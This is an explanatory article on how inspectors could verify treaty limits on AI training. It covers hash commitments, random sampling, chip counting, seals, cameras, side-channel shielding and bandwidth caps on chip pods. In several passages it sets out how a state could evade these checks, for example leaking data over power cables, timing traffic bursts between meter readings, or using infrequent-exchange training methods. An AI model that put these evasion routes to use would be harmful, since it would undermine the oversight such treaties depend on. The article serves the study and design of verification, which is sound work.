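# Verifying what AI training was done on controlled chips

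## What would inspectors have to verify?

In arms control, verification means confirming that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. For AI, it means establishing what a party computed on its AI chips, above all which models it trained, when that party may have reasons to hide some of the work. Researchers only began writing about this problem in detail around 2023. Public sources describe no such inspection regime in operation, and most of the methods exist as designs, laboratory tests or small demonstrations.

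Suppose two rival states sign a treaty under which each must declare every training run above 10^25 arithmetic operations. One of them owns a data centre with ten thousand AI chips. It has declared a single run above the limit and says it used the chips for the rest of the year to process customers' requests. Inspectors from the other state can count the chips, but the owner could have used them for a month to train a second large model, and nothing on the outside of the machines would show it. The owner also will not let the inspectors read its code or copy its models, which are commercial secrets and may be military ones.

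*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security for the parties. The Prover runs the data centre and must show what it computed. The Verifier checks the Prover's claims, and may be a rival state, an international body or its inspectors. Some treaties would give each state both roles, since each must demonstrate its own compliance while examining the other's (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*).

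### Operations, steps and checkpoints

The treaty in this example sets its threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that may have a fractional part. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a FLOP threshold as an imperfect but fairly straightforward way to single out advanced development. It puts the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10^25 operations.

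Treaty proposals differ widely on how much computation to allow in AI training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give a figure. Their outright bans start between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, and three of the four also require licensing or monitoring, starting between 10^22 and 10^25. Some proposals also limit a facility's operations per second, which restricts what it could do regardless of what it has done so far. Koopmanschap and Barten expect any such limit to need lowering over time, because better algorithms reach the same capabilities with less computation.

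An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number formats usual for training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, ten thousand chips would reach 10^25 operations in about a month. The inspectors in the example are looking for one misreported month in twelve.

A model consists of weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, which start at random values. A large training run adjusts them by repeating the same step many thousands of times over weeks or months. In each step, the chips run a small batch of the training data through the model and measure the error. They then compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Each chip handles only part of the batch or of the model, so the chips have to exchange and combine their results before any of them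 can continue. Software called the optimiser then adjusts the weights, and the next step starts from the adjusted values.

The software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the optimiser's internal state. Operators need checkpoints regardless of inspections, because without them every interruption would send the run back to its beginning. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, nearly eight times a day, according to figures that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) cite in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

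The same files are useful to a Verifier. With two neighbouring checkpoints, and the code, data and random seeds that the Prover used between them, someone else can do a rerun, which means repeating that stretch of training to check whether the earlier checkpoint leads to the later one. The training transcript is the full record that makes a rerun possible (code, data, seeds and checkpoints in order). A declared workload is a computation that the Prover has reported in enough detail for someone to check it.

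Gradients travel over the cluster's internal network as east-west, or backend, traffic. Training data, customer requests and responses, and any finished model that leaves the building travel over north-south, or frontend, links, which connect the cluster to the outside world. East-west traffic is much larger in volume. A gradient holds one number per weight, so at two bytes per number, the gradient for a model with 100 billion weights is 200 gigabytes, and the chips produce a new one at every training step.

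The evidence a Verifier collects therefore depends on where it attaches a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting their device on the north-south links, though they have not yet built it in hardware. A tap there makes it hard to carry the results of a secret computation out of the building unnoticed, but it does not stop the computation. Taps on the east-west network would capture the numbers that go into the computation.

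### Fixing a record without revealing it

A Prover does not want to hand over its checkpoints, and a Verifier cannot rely on records that the Prover could rewrite before an inspection. A commitment addresses both problems. It is a short fingerprint that fixes data at a given time without disclosing them, and it is usually made with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string that is typically 256 bits long. The same file always produces the same string, and even the smallest change to the file produces a very different one. For the hash functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string, or to work back from a string to an unknown file.

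When a Prover sends the Verifier the hash of a checkpoint, it commits to that checkpoint's contents. If the Verifier later asks about the checkpoint, the Prover provides the file in a protected location, where a computer hashes it again and checks that the two hashes match. Until then, the Verifier holds only the hash. The Prover must keep the original data for as long as the Verifier might challenge it.

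If a file has only a few possible contents, a Verifier who holds its hash could identify the contents by hashing every candidate and looking for a match. To prevent this, the Prover adds a random string, called a salt, to the file before hashing it. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for auditing companies that fine-tune language models for clients, the company draws a new 256-bit salt at every training step and hashes it together with the record of that step. Each record also contains a hash link that fixes its place in the order, so the company cannot reorder the steps later.

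According to *ReplayAudit*, a valid hash does not by itself certify that the computation took place. A Prover can commit to an invented record as easily as to a true one, but it can't change that record after learning which part the Verifier wants to examine.

### Four claims to check

A working paper by Baker and colleagues, which has not yet gone through formal peer review, divides the inspectors' task of verifying that the data centre complied into four subgoals.

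- **1A: The declared uses are reported accurately.** The Prover says that a certain run, with certain code and data, produced a certain model. The Verifier has to find out whether it did. The same question arises for declared work other than training, such as answering customers' requests.
- **1B: The declared uses obey the rules.** An honest report can describe a violation. The training data may contain prohibited biological sequences, for instance, or the Prover may have released a model without a required approval.
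- **2A: Known clusters have no undeclared uses.** The second large model in the example would fall here, if the Prover left it out of the declaration.
- **2B: There are no hidden clusters.** The Prover may own chips that it never declared, in a building that the inspectors have never visited.

If all four claims hold, then the Prover made no prohibited large-scale use of AI chips. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and they do not promise to catch anything much smaller.

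The four subgoals also depend on one another. A Prover that wants to cheat will do it wherever detection is least likely, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance at the weakest of the four. Excellent checks on three subgoals add little if the fourth is poorly checked. Even this rule of thumb somewhat overstates the chance of detection, because a Prover could split a violation between known and hidden chips and keep each part too small for inspectors to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a buffer by setting the limit for each subgoal at, say, half the limit for the whole.

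The methods in the sections below mainly serve 1A and 2A, the two questions about what known chips computed. Subgoal 1B depends on the rule in question and on unsettled tests of models and data. Subgoal 2B is a search for buildings and chips. It matters because even flawless inspection of known data centres would do little for a treaty if a rival could hide a comparable one. Koopmanschap and Barten consider 2B the part most likely to fail as thresholds are lowered. They estimate that satellites and other sources can mostly find facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents (some 10 megawatts) if nobody is trying to hide them, but cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They add that the lower figure rests on a single analysis of open sources and that intelligence agencies may do better.

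1A and 2A are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence. If the Prover truthfully describes the run it declared but hides a second run on half of its chips, every rerun of the declared work will succeed and the Verifier will learn nothing about the second run. Measuring the building's total activity is not enough either, because it doesn't show that the declared work accounts for that activity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a theoretical study of power meters, has to assume that the declared computation really ran, because a power reading cannot confirm this. A Prover could declare a large, innocent workload, never run it, and use the electricity for something else. So the Verifier needs both an accurate list of what the chips did and reason to believe that the list accounts for all of their capacity.

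Baker and colleagues identify more than twenty mechanisms that could help with one subgoal or another, and group them into six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four subgoals without the others:

1. security features built into AI chips;
2. network taps;
3. analogue sensors, such as power meters, together with reruns of declared work;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
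6. national intelligence.

The three layers that rely on people could start soon, but it is unclear how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect the three technical layers to remain vulnerable to circumvention until much more research is done. Harack and colleagues similarly concluded in 2025 that rules about data-centre computation could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort.

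### Why random checks deter a cheat

No Verifier could rerun everything, because rerunning a month of computation on ten thousand chips would take another month on ten thousand chips. In the practical proposals, the Verifier checks a small random sample instead. The argument for sampling depends on an assumption about the kind of cheating the Verifier would face.

*Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, uses the term "covert adversary" for a party that is willing to cheat but does not want others to find out. This falls between the two models of a dishonest party that cryptographers had mostly used. In one, the party follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should. In the other, it will do anything, and protocols that protect against it are inefficient. Aumann and Lindell thought the covert adversary described many commercial, political and diplomatic settings,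 where getting caught damages a party's reputation.

A protocol that is secure in this sense guarantees that any attempt to cheat will be detected with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor, but it does not prevent cheating. The paper's construction achieves this with a spot check. One party prepares several copies of an encrypted computation, the other picks all but one at random and opens them for inspection, and the parties use the remaining copy. A forger who tampers with one copy escapes detection half the time if there are two copies, and one time in ten if there are ten.

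For a training record the arithmetic is just as short. Let *p* be the share of records that the Prover falsified and *k* the number of records that the Verifier checks. A single random check misses the falsified part with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a Verifier that makes 3,200 checks on a Prover that falsified 0.1 per cent of its records. The chance that every check misses the falsified records is 0.999^3,200, or about 4 per cent, so the Verifier has a 96 per cent chance of catching the falsification. The formula does not include the total number of records, so a data centre that produces a hundred times as many needs no more checks to detect the same falsified share with the same probability.

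| Share of records falsified | 300 checks | 3,200 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 95% |

In the example of the ten thousand chips, disguising a month of secret training as ordinary work would falsify about a twelfth of the year's records, assuming that each record covers an equal amount of computation. About 35 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. The 3,200 checks matter for much smaller violations, such as hiding a tenth of a per cent of the centre's yearly output. That is roughly 10^23 operations, which is a hundredth of the treaty's limit but above the level at which the strictest of the proposals would begin monitoring.

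The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the stakes. Suppose that the Prover gains *G* from a successful violation, and that if discovered it loses *L* and keeps none of its gains. At 96 per cent detection, cheating loses on average if *L* is more than a twenty-fourth of *G*. Most disputes would meet that condition, but a state that expects a decisive lead over its rival and little punishment may not, and a state that does not mind exposure is not a covert adversary. The assumption that a discovered cheat keeps nothing is also doubtful where discovery comes late. The formula does not account for time, whereas Wasil and colleagues ask that warnings be reliable and also early enough to arrive before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

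The formula also holds only under conditions that a Prover will try to break. First, the sample must be random, and the Prover must not know it in advance. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol for doing this in audits of private datasets, such as secret test questions for AI models. The owner commits to every item before a public source of random numbers, which neither the owner nor the auditor controls, picks the items to open. If the owner fails to produce one of them, the audit fails. The commitment has to come before the selection because an owner who already knew which items would be opened could fix only those.

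An owner might also cheat more subtly by committing to the same data several times under slightly different fingerprints, waiting for each selection, and presenting only one that missed the bad items. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if ten of 1,000 items are bad and a tenth of the items are opened, a single honest draw misses every bad item with probability 0.35. With five secret attempts, the probability that at least one misses them all rises to 0.88. Their protocol counters this by allowing only one commitment under each agreed name. This works only if at least one registration server is honest and the auditor accepts no other name.

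The formula also assumes that checking a false record always reveals that it is false. If the check works only half the time, the effective value of *p* is halved, and the 96 per cent in the example drops to 80. If the Prover can forge records that pass every check, no number of checks will help. This is a real concern for training, since a rerun on different hardware may not reproduce the original numbers exactly, and a forger can exploit any tolerance the Verifier allows for such differences.

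Random sampling is also unlikely to catch a falsehood confined to very few records. If a Prover secretly trained a model and spliced it into an otherwise genuine transcript at one point, perhaps only one record in a million might be false, and 3,200 random checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. To catch such a splice, a Verifier has to look for it deliberately, for example by examining every place where the weights change abruptly.

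The last condition is completeness. Sampling can reveal false entries in the records the Prover committed to, but it cannot reveal records the Prover left out. Karamuk and colleagues note that election auditors face the same limit and check for missing ballots separately. For a data centre, that separate check is subgoal 2A, and it needs evidence from outside the Prover's own files, such as the power the chips draw or the traffic on their cables.

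## How can a data centre be sealed and watched?

Power meters on every feed and network taps on every cable in the building plans cover the whole data centre only if the plans are complete and the machines are the ones the Prover declared. A Prover that swapped some declared chips for faster ones could fit a second training run alongside the first. Extra chips in an unlisted room could do the same work without their power use showing up on any meter. Chips with a secret connection could exchange gradients, or send a finished model out of the building, without passing a tap. The measurements and reruns in later sections depend on none of this having happened.

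The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has the most practice in this kind of physical control. Its main method is accountancy, in which inspectors count and measure the material and compare the results with the operator's books. Cameras and seals then preserve those findings until the inspectors return, which the agency calls continuity of knowledge. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) records 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities in 2009, with 1,133 cameras in place and some 28,000 seals checked. These measures are still only proposals for AI data centres.

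### Counting the chips

Wasil and colleagues suggest giving every AI chip a unique identifier, which inspectors would compare with a declared inventory while looking for signs of tampering. If the Prover has removed or replaced 500 of a site's 100,000 chips, or 0.5 per cent, the sampling formula from the previous section gives a probability of 0.995^*k* that *k* random checks find none of them. Inspectors therefore need 598 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing or replaced chip, and 919 for a 99 per cent chance.

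At the speed assumed earlier, 500 H100s would need about 19 months to reach the treaty's limit of 10^25 operations. To reach it in a month, the Prover would have to take 10,000 chips, a tenth of the site, and 29 checks would probably expose that. The Prover could instead take 500 chips from each of twenty such sites, but 600 checks spread at random across all twenty sites would still have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it.

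These numbers depend on how the inspectors draw the sample and what they do at each chip. If they only pick entries from the Prover's list and look for the matching chips, they can discover that a listed chip is missing but not that the list omits a chip. They also have to pick positions in the building and look them up in the list, and walk through the rooms that supposedly contain no chips. A typical server holds eight chips, and a Prover might remove whole servers, in which case checking all eight chips in one server reveals little more than checking one. The 600 checks should therefore be spread across about 600 different servers.

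A replacement chip could also carry a copy of the original's label. If a check recognises a replaced chip only half the time, inspectors need about 1,200 checks for the same assurance. They could identify each chip by a secret key stored inside it, but they would then have to trust the chip, which a later section discusses.

A chain of custody, which is a continuous record of who held each chip and where, covers the time before and after a one-day inventory. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a scheme in which inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored building. They consider this feasible because production is concentrated in a few companies. TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Inspectors must also track failed chips, because otherwise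 someone hiding a chip could claim it had broken and been thrown away.

Chips that already exist are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, according to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no publicly known owner. A chain of custody that starts when a treaty is signed would contain no record of where those chips went before then.

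### Seals

A seal shows whether someone has opened something since the last visit. At nuclear sites, the IAEA treats the seal, which carries a unique identity, as part of a system that also includes the container and the wire or other fastening. Inspectors have to examine all three, because someone could cut through the back of a cabinet and leave its seal intact. They send some types of seal to headquarters for examination after a single use and verify others on the spot. The agency also stresses that its seals give no physical protection. Someone with a pair of cutters can still get in, but they will leave evidence if the seal works.

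In a data centre, inspectors could seal server cases, network cabinets, unused sockets and the housings of their own taps. Maintenance makes this difficult. Nuclear seals often stay closed for months or years, but a large training cluster like Meta's breaks down several times a day, and some faults bring a technician to the racks. Inspectors will have to attend many openings if they seal each rack, but if they seal only the room, a technician already inside can reach everything.

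Inspectors also need permission to attach seals. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) describes the IAEA's agreement with European states, which allows the agency to do so only where the detailed arrangements provide for it. An AI treaty would need similar clauses for racks and cable ducts, which operators may not want outsiders to touch.

### What makes camera footage trustworthy

Cameras can record who opens a rack and what they carry in or out. But the cameras are in a building that the Prover controls, and the Verifier may not see the pictures until weeks later. The Verifier needs to know that the pictures came from the right camera at the right time, and that nobody has altered them.

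The camera signs each image by computing a hash of it and encoding the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the image is unaltered. The signed data should also include the time, because otherwise the Prover could pass off old footage as current.

Signing only helps if it happens close to the image sensor, inside a housing that nobody can open unnoticed. Otherwise the Prover could feed false pictures into the part that signs them. The IAEA's newer cameras, called the next generation surveillance system, keep the sensor, the critical electronics and the keys in a sealed core. An IAEA article describes three layers of cryptographic protection and a mechanism in the core that actively detects tampering. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, the housings also record the details of any attempt to tamper. Because the signatures rely on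 public keys, several inspectorates or states can use the same camera without adding security of their own.

Cutting the power is the simplest way to disable a camera. One of the multi-camera systems in the agency's 2011 handbook runs for about 48 hours without outside power, and a portable battery model runs for up to 100 days. The cameras also keep a local copy of what they transmit, so the record survives if someone cuts the data line. Destroying a camera erases only the pictures it has not yet sent out of the building.

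A picture with a valid signature can still show a false scene, for example if someone holds a photograph of a closed rack in front of the lens. In 2011 the agency was developing a laser range finder to detect this trick. A cruder method is to leave the camera in the dark, which the agency counters with battery-powered lamps. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the agency often covers a possible removal route with two devices that do not share a weakness, such as a seal and a camera.

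Cameras must also take pictures often enough to catch what they are watching for. The IAEA sets the interval so that any moving object appears in at least two images, which show its direction. The portable model stores up to 150,000 images, or one every 58 seconds over 100 days. That is often enough to catch someone moving a heavy container of nuclear fuel, but it could miss someone plugging in a cable, which takes a few seconds. The newer cameras can take a picture every second, and review software can pick out the moments when the scene changes. But the scene in a busy server hall often changes for innocent reasons, and the IAEA finds cameras most effective in storage areas where little happens.

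### Inspectors, guards and the building itself

Inspectors have to respond when a seal is broken or a camera stops working. Wasil and colleagues distinguish periodic visits, inspectors who stay on the site permanently, and challenge inspections, which a suspicious party can demand at short notice. Arms control has precedents for all three. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 short inspections a year, mainly to count specific weapons, while the earlier START I also provided for continuous monitoring at certain facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight AI proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections and five include tamper-proof cameras.

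The IAEA relies on cameras because having people watch every site around the clock would be too expensive. Permanent inspectors may be affordable for a small number of very large data centres, since a few inspectors cost little compared with billions of dollars' worth of chips. They could accompany technicians to sealed racks and take custody of removed parts. To make bribery or collusion harder, the teams could combine people from several organisations who monitor one another.

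Inspection would ideally begin during construction, before the chips arrive. A duct or cable inside a concrete wall is easy to see while the wall is being built and very hard to find afterwards. The think tank IAPS warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that attackers can also tamper with cables, cooling equipment and power systems before installation. A Verifier could compare the building with its plans as it goes up and examine a sample of parts on delivery. Existing data centres cannot be inspected this way, so designs for them draw the boundary further in, around groups of racks.

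### Channels that are not in the cable plan

A network tap records only what travels through its cable. Computers also give off radio waves, make sound, and vary the current they draw from the mains, and all of these can carry data. If the Prover used such a channel deliberately, the taps would show nothing unusual.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed public treatment of this problem for AI verification. MIRI studies how states could limit AI development. The post is based on a three-week literature survey and proposes a design that nobody has built.

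MIRI notes that the Verifier does not have to stop every leak. A model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, takes more than three years to send at 5,000 bits a second. But the experiments in the survey show that some defence is still necessary. One team sent 300,000 bits a second by radio from ordinary computer memory to a receiver right beside it, and 100,000 through 15 centimetres of concrete. At the higher rate, sending the same model would take about three weeks. MIRI therefore aims to limit the combined rate of all hidden channels to a few thousand bits a second.

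The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate *C* at which any channel can carry data:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*B* is the width of the frequency band in use, *S* the power of the signal and *N* the power of the noise. The Verifier can weaken the signal with shielding or add noise with a jammer. To limit a band one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or −62 decibels, where every ten decibels is a factor of ten in power.

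MIRI's design encloses each group of eight racks in sheet metal and adds a defence against each way a signal could leave.

| Route | Proposed defence |
|---|---|
| Radio | Metal walls with bent ducts, metal sheets between racks, jammers and listening antennas |
| Power cables | Filters that pass mains current and block faster signals, with added noise for the frequencies that remain |
| Sound and vibration | Air gaps between racks, vibration-damping mounts, acoustic sensors |
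| Cooling water | A transparent tank where the water falls through air, with electrical grounding |
| Hidden signals in optical fibre | Verifier-controlled equipment that receives the data and sends it out afresh |
| Drilling from below | A tempered glass plate under each rack, which shatters when drilled |

A jammer could also mask a secret transmitter's signal. MIRI suggests two ways to deal with this. The jammer can pause at moments the Prover cannot predict while a sensor checks for other signals, or the sensor can be given the jamming pattern in advance and subtract it from what it receives. In tests with ordinary radios, subtraction reduced the jamming by 39 decibels, leaving about one part in 8,000 of its power.

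Shielding has performed well in published tests. According to MIRI, some existing enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by about 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. But an enclosure for AI racks needs openings for large volumes of air, heavy power cables and many optical fibres, and MIRI proposes a cheaper construction whose performance nobody has measured. MIRI's calculation also assumes that the jamming reaches the receiver at full strength. This is plausible between neighbouring racks, but for a receiver outside, the walls weaken the jamming as much as the signal, so the benefits of shielding and jamming do not simply multiply.

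Data could also leak through power cables, because commercial filters let some low-frequency signals through. MIRI estimates that each cable could carry 10,000 to 67,000 bits a second this way, or 0.6 to 4.3 million bits a second for a group of racks with 64 cables. MIRI expects that adding noise to the cables would cut this to tens of bits a second per cable, but it has not tested this on a cluster.

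The building's outer walls would need a limit of their own, because leaks from separate enclosures add up. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 174 of these enclosures, if each rack holds 72 chips. If every enclosure leaked 5,000 bits a second and each sent a different part of the model, all 70 billion weights would be out in about a week instead of three years. Even one enclosure leaking at that rate could send about 600 characters of text a second, or roughly a hundred novels a day. A secretly trained model could therefore stay where it is and send out its answers, unless the inspectors also wipe the machines' memory from time to time.

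MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. Parts for the whole site would cost $6 million to $26 million, not including guards and inspections. The estimate is uncertain mainly because manufacturers make suitable power filters to order, largely by hand.

### Is tamper-proofing possible?

Inspectors would need far fewer guards if they could lock their instruments in a box that nobody can open or alter, but Baker and colleagues still list tamper-proof enclosures for servers among the things yet to be designed. The record of arms control suggests that trusted equipment is hard to build. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, reports that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear states would both trust, and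 succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The host fears that the device will leak its secrets, the inspector fears that the host has tampered with it, and no accepted method can prove to either that a complex circuit has no hidden weakness. A Prover can also buy or build copies of the equipment and practise on them in private for as long as it likes.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, replies that this is the wrong standard, and that treaty hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as IAEA equipment does. The working draft from MIRI takes a similar approach. It assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the hardware continuously, and it asks both sides to trust only parts without any computing logic, such as optical splitters and metal walls. Either side could remove one of these parts without warning and take it to its own laboratory. A Prover with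 a good attack would then have to get past the box, the camera and the guard at once, and would still risk that part being picked next. Like random sampling, this deters a covert adversary but not a state that is willing to expel the inspectors.

Random removal has limits when the suspect part is a server. X-rays can reveal differences from a reference design without destroying anything, and inspectors can look for deeper changes with a full teardown. But MIRI's side-channel post leaves open whether a teardown would favour the inspector or a capable state that has hidden something inside a component. The example site has about 1,400 racks, at roughly $4 million each. If the Prover modified one per cent of them, inspectors who took ten apart would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding a modified rack, even if they never overlooked anything. A 95 per cent chance would require taking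 apart some 270 racks, worth over a billion dollars. Inspectors would have to concentrate on cheap components that make good hiding places, or spread the removals over years.

Apparent signs of tampering can also have innocent causes, such as a technician carelessly breaking a seal or a camera's power supply failing. If the Verifier excuses every such event, the Prover can disguise an attack as an accident, but if it treats every one as a violation, the treaty will not last long. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to respond to a broken seal, for example by taking a fresh inventory of everything behind it and removing several parts for examination.

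## Can slow network links rule out a large training run?

By counting chips and sealing racks, inspectors can establish which machines are in the building, but not what the machines compute. Rearranging the cluster can narrow that down by making a large training run too slow to be practical, whatever software the Prover chooses. The Prover divides its chips into small groups, called pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything else. A pod can still answer customers' questions, but it cannot exchange data with other pods fast enough for a training run that spans many of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adapted the idea from an earlier proposal for factories to build chips in fixed sets. The public evidence for this approach consists of calculations and small prototypes.

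### Gradients and text

When many pods train one model together, each pod has to send out its gradient and receive the combined one at every step. A pod serving customers holds its own copy of the model and works independently, so its outside links carry little more than questions and answers.

At two bytes per number, the gradient of a model with one trillion weights is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link of 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good home broadband connection, would take about 4.4 hours to send it once. A run of 100,000 steps that sent the gradient once per step would spend about 50 years sending gradients.

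Text takes far less data to send. Language models process it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 17 bits, or about two bytes, are enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 128,000. Sending that single gradient therefore takes about as much data as sending a trillion tokens of conversation.

Scher and Thiergart work out a limit for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 H100s. They keep 128 chips as the pod size because a pod should be large enough to serve such a model efficiently but not much larger. The gradient is about 810 gigabytes and a training step took 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. Extrapolating from a test on 16 chips, they estimate that the same pod could read about 40,000 tokens of customers' text a second. That is 85 kilobytes, so the training traffic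 is 1.5 million times larger.

A Prover that wanted to cheat would try to communicate less during training, so Scher and Thiergart assume that it can make its updates 100 times smaller and send them 100 times less often. This lowers the requirement to 13 megabytes a second. They suggest an illustrative cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second in each direction. The text still fits under this cap, but even training with the reduced updates would run about a hundred times slower. In the example treaty, the secret month-long run on ten thousand chips would take more than eight years. Training on a single pod, without using the links, would be slightly faster, at about six years at the speed assumed earlier.

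The Prover could also use pipeline parallelism, giving each pod a few consecutive layers of the model and passing the intermediate results for every token from one pod to the next. This avoids sending whole gradients between pods. In Scher and Thiergart's example of 128 pods and an unusually narrow model, the cap allows 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if the Prover compresses the results a hundredfold. Meta's run processed about 2.6 million tokens a second.

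### A switch that inspectors can check

Scher and Thiergart proposed fitting each pod's outside link with a physical switch that has a slow setting of about 1 megabit a second and a normal setting of about 400 gigabits a second. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch's position without seeing any code, weights or data. Scher and Thiergart expected such equipment to take less than two years to develop.

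At the slow setting, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing the fast setting occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. These fast periods would need safeguards, because at 400 gigabits a second a pod could send a complete, uncompressed gradient in 16 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, suggest first sending the weights to a server that the Verifier trusts, which would confirm that the treaty allows them and then pass them on. Loading requires only a fast incoming link, so the outgoing link could stay slow throughout.

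Such a low cap also makes hidden channels more valuable. Eight racks of 72 chips make four or five pods, with a combined allowance of about 4.5 million bits a second. MIRI estimates that up to 4.3 million bits a second could leak past the filters on those racks' power cables, which would nearly double their total bandwidth. The cap therefore needs the shielding and added noise described in the previous section.

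If the switches stay in the slow position all year, the inspectors know only that a large run in which many pods exchange full gradients at every step was impractical. They do not know what any pod computed, because a centre could stay under the cap while serving customers, forecasting the weather or training a separate small model in every pod. To tell which model a pod was serving, they would need the content of the traffic, which the next section covers.

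### A test on four chips

MIRI has published a small test of the idea. Scher supervised the test, so it is not an independent check of his proposal. Sarbakysh and Moskvin connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, ran various workloads, and installed software that counted the bytes passing between the servers. They treated 1 megabyte a second as the limit, eight times the cap in the 2024 proposal.

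Ordinary training of two small language models, the larger with eight billion weights, produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of network traffic a second, while answering text requests produced about 10 kilobytes a second. The researchers then tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the servers exchange and average their changes. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which set off the alarm.

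Scher and Thiergart had worried that a cap might rule out image and video generation. In the test, traffic from both stayed below 1 megabyte a second. But generating one image every two seconds caused peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second, more than five times what the 2024 proposal would allow, and a pod of 128 modern chips would generate images much faster than these servers did. Video needed less bandwidth because the chips spend longer computing each clip.

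Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the test leaves most of the security problem open. The counting software ran on the Prover's own machines, where an average developer could falsify its reports. A Prover could also time bursts of traffic to fall between the software's 15-second readings, but a second alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour caught them. They cite a separate prototype by the engineering firm Amodo that moves the limiter onto dedicated network processors. A rival state would want the device in a sealed housing that the state had helped to build.

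### Lucid Computing's traffic shaper

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more elaborate version. Lucid sells verification products, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It plans a prototype but has not built the design or had anyone attack it. An AI research tool produced the calculations behind the paper's main numbers.

Each pod in this design is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, just large enough to serve a model of six trillion weights, Lucid's estimate of the size of a current frontier model. A device called a traffic shaper limits each pod to an average of 1 gigabit a second in each direction, measured over a minute. This is a thousand times the cap Scher and Thiergart suggest. Lucid calculates that a rack processing text at full capacity needs 5 to 6 megabytes a second, and up to 60 if customers send many images. Faster chips handle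 more text, so any cap has to rise as chips improve.

One of the two ways Lucid makes up for the looser cap is by relying on the secret model being too big for a pod. Training takes much more memory than serving, because the chips must also hold gradients and the optimiser's state. A model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the current size, would need 480 terabytes at 8 bytes per weight, and a pod has 13.5 terabytes of its fastest memory. One copy of the model would fill 36 pods, or 16 if the Prover also used the slower memory in each rack. Methods like DiLoCo then lose most of their advantage, because the pods sharing a copy have to exchange intermediate results for every token.

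The second measure is a router that sends each incoming request to a random pod. Under pipeline parallelism, the results from one slice of the model are useful only to pods that hold the next slice, and most deliveries would go to the wrong place. Lucid estimates the minimum slowdown as

*τ* × 2(*S* − 1) × *b* / (*f* × *β*)

*τ* is the number of tokens a pod could process each second without the cap, *S* the number of slices, *b* the bytes that cross each boundary per token, *f* the share of pods where a delivery is useful, and *β* the cap in bytes per second. The factor of 2 accounts for training sending results forward through the model and corrections back. With 12,000 tokens per second, 16 slices, 32 kilobytes per token, one useful pod in 16, and a cap of 125 megabytes per second, the slowdown is about 1,500-fold. If the Prover compresses the results fourfold, the slowdown falls to about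 370-fold.

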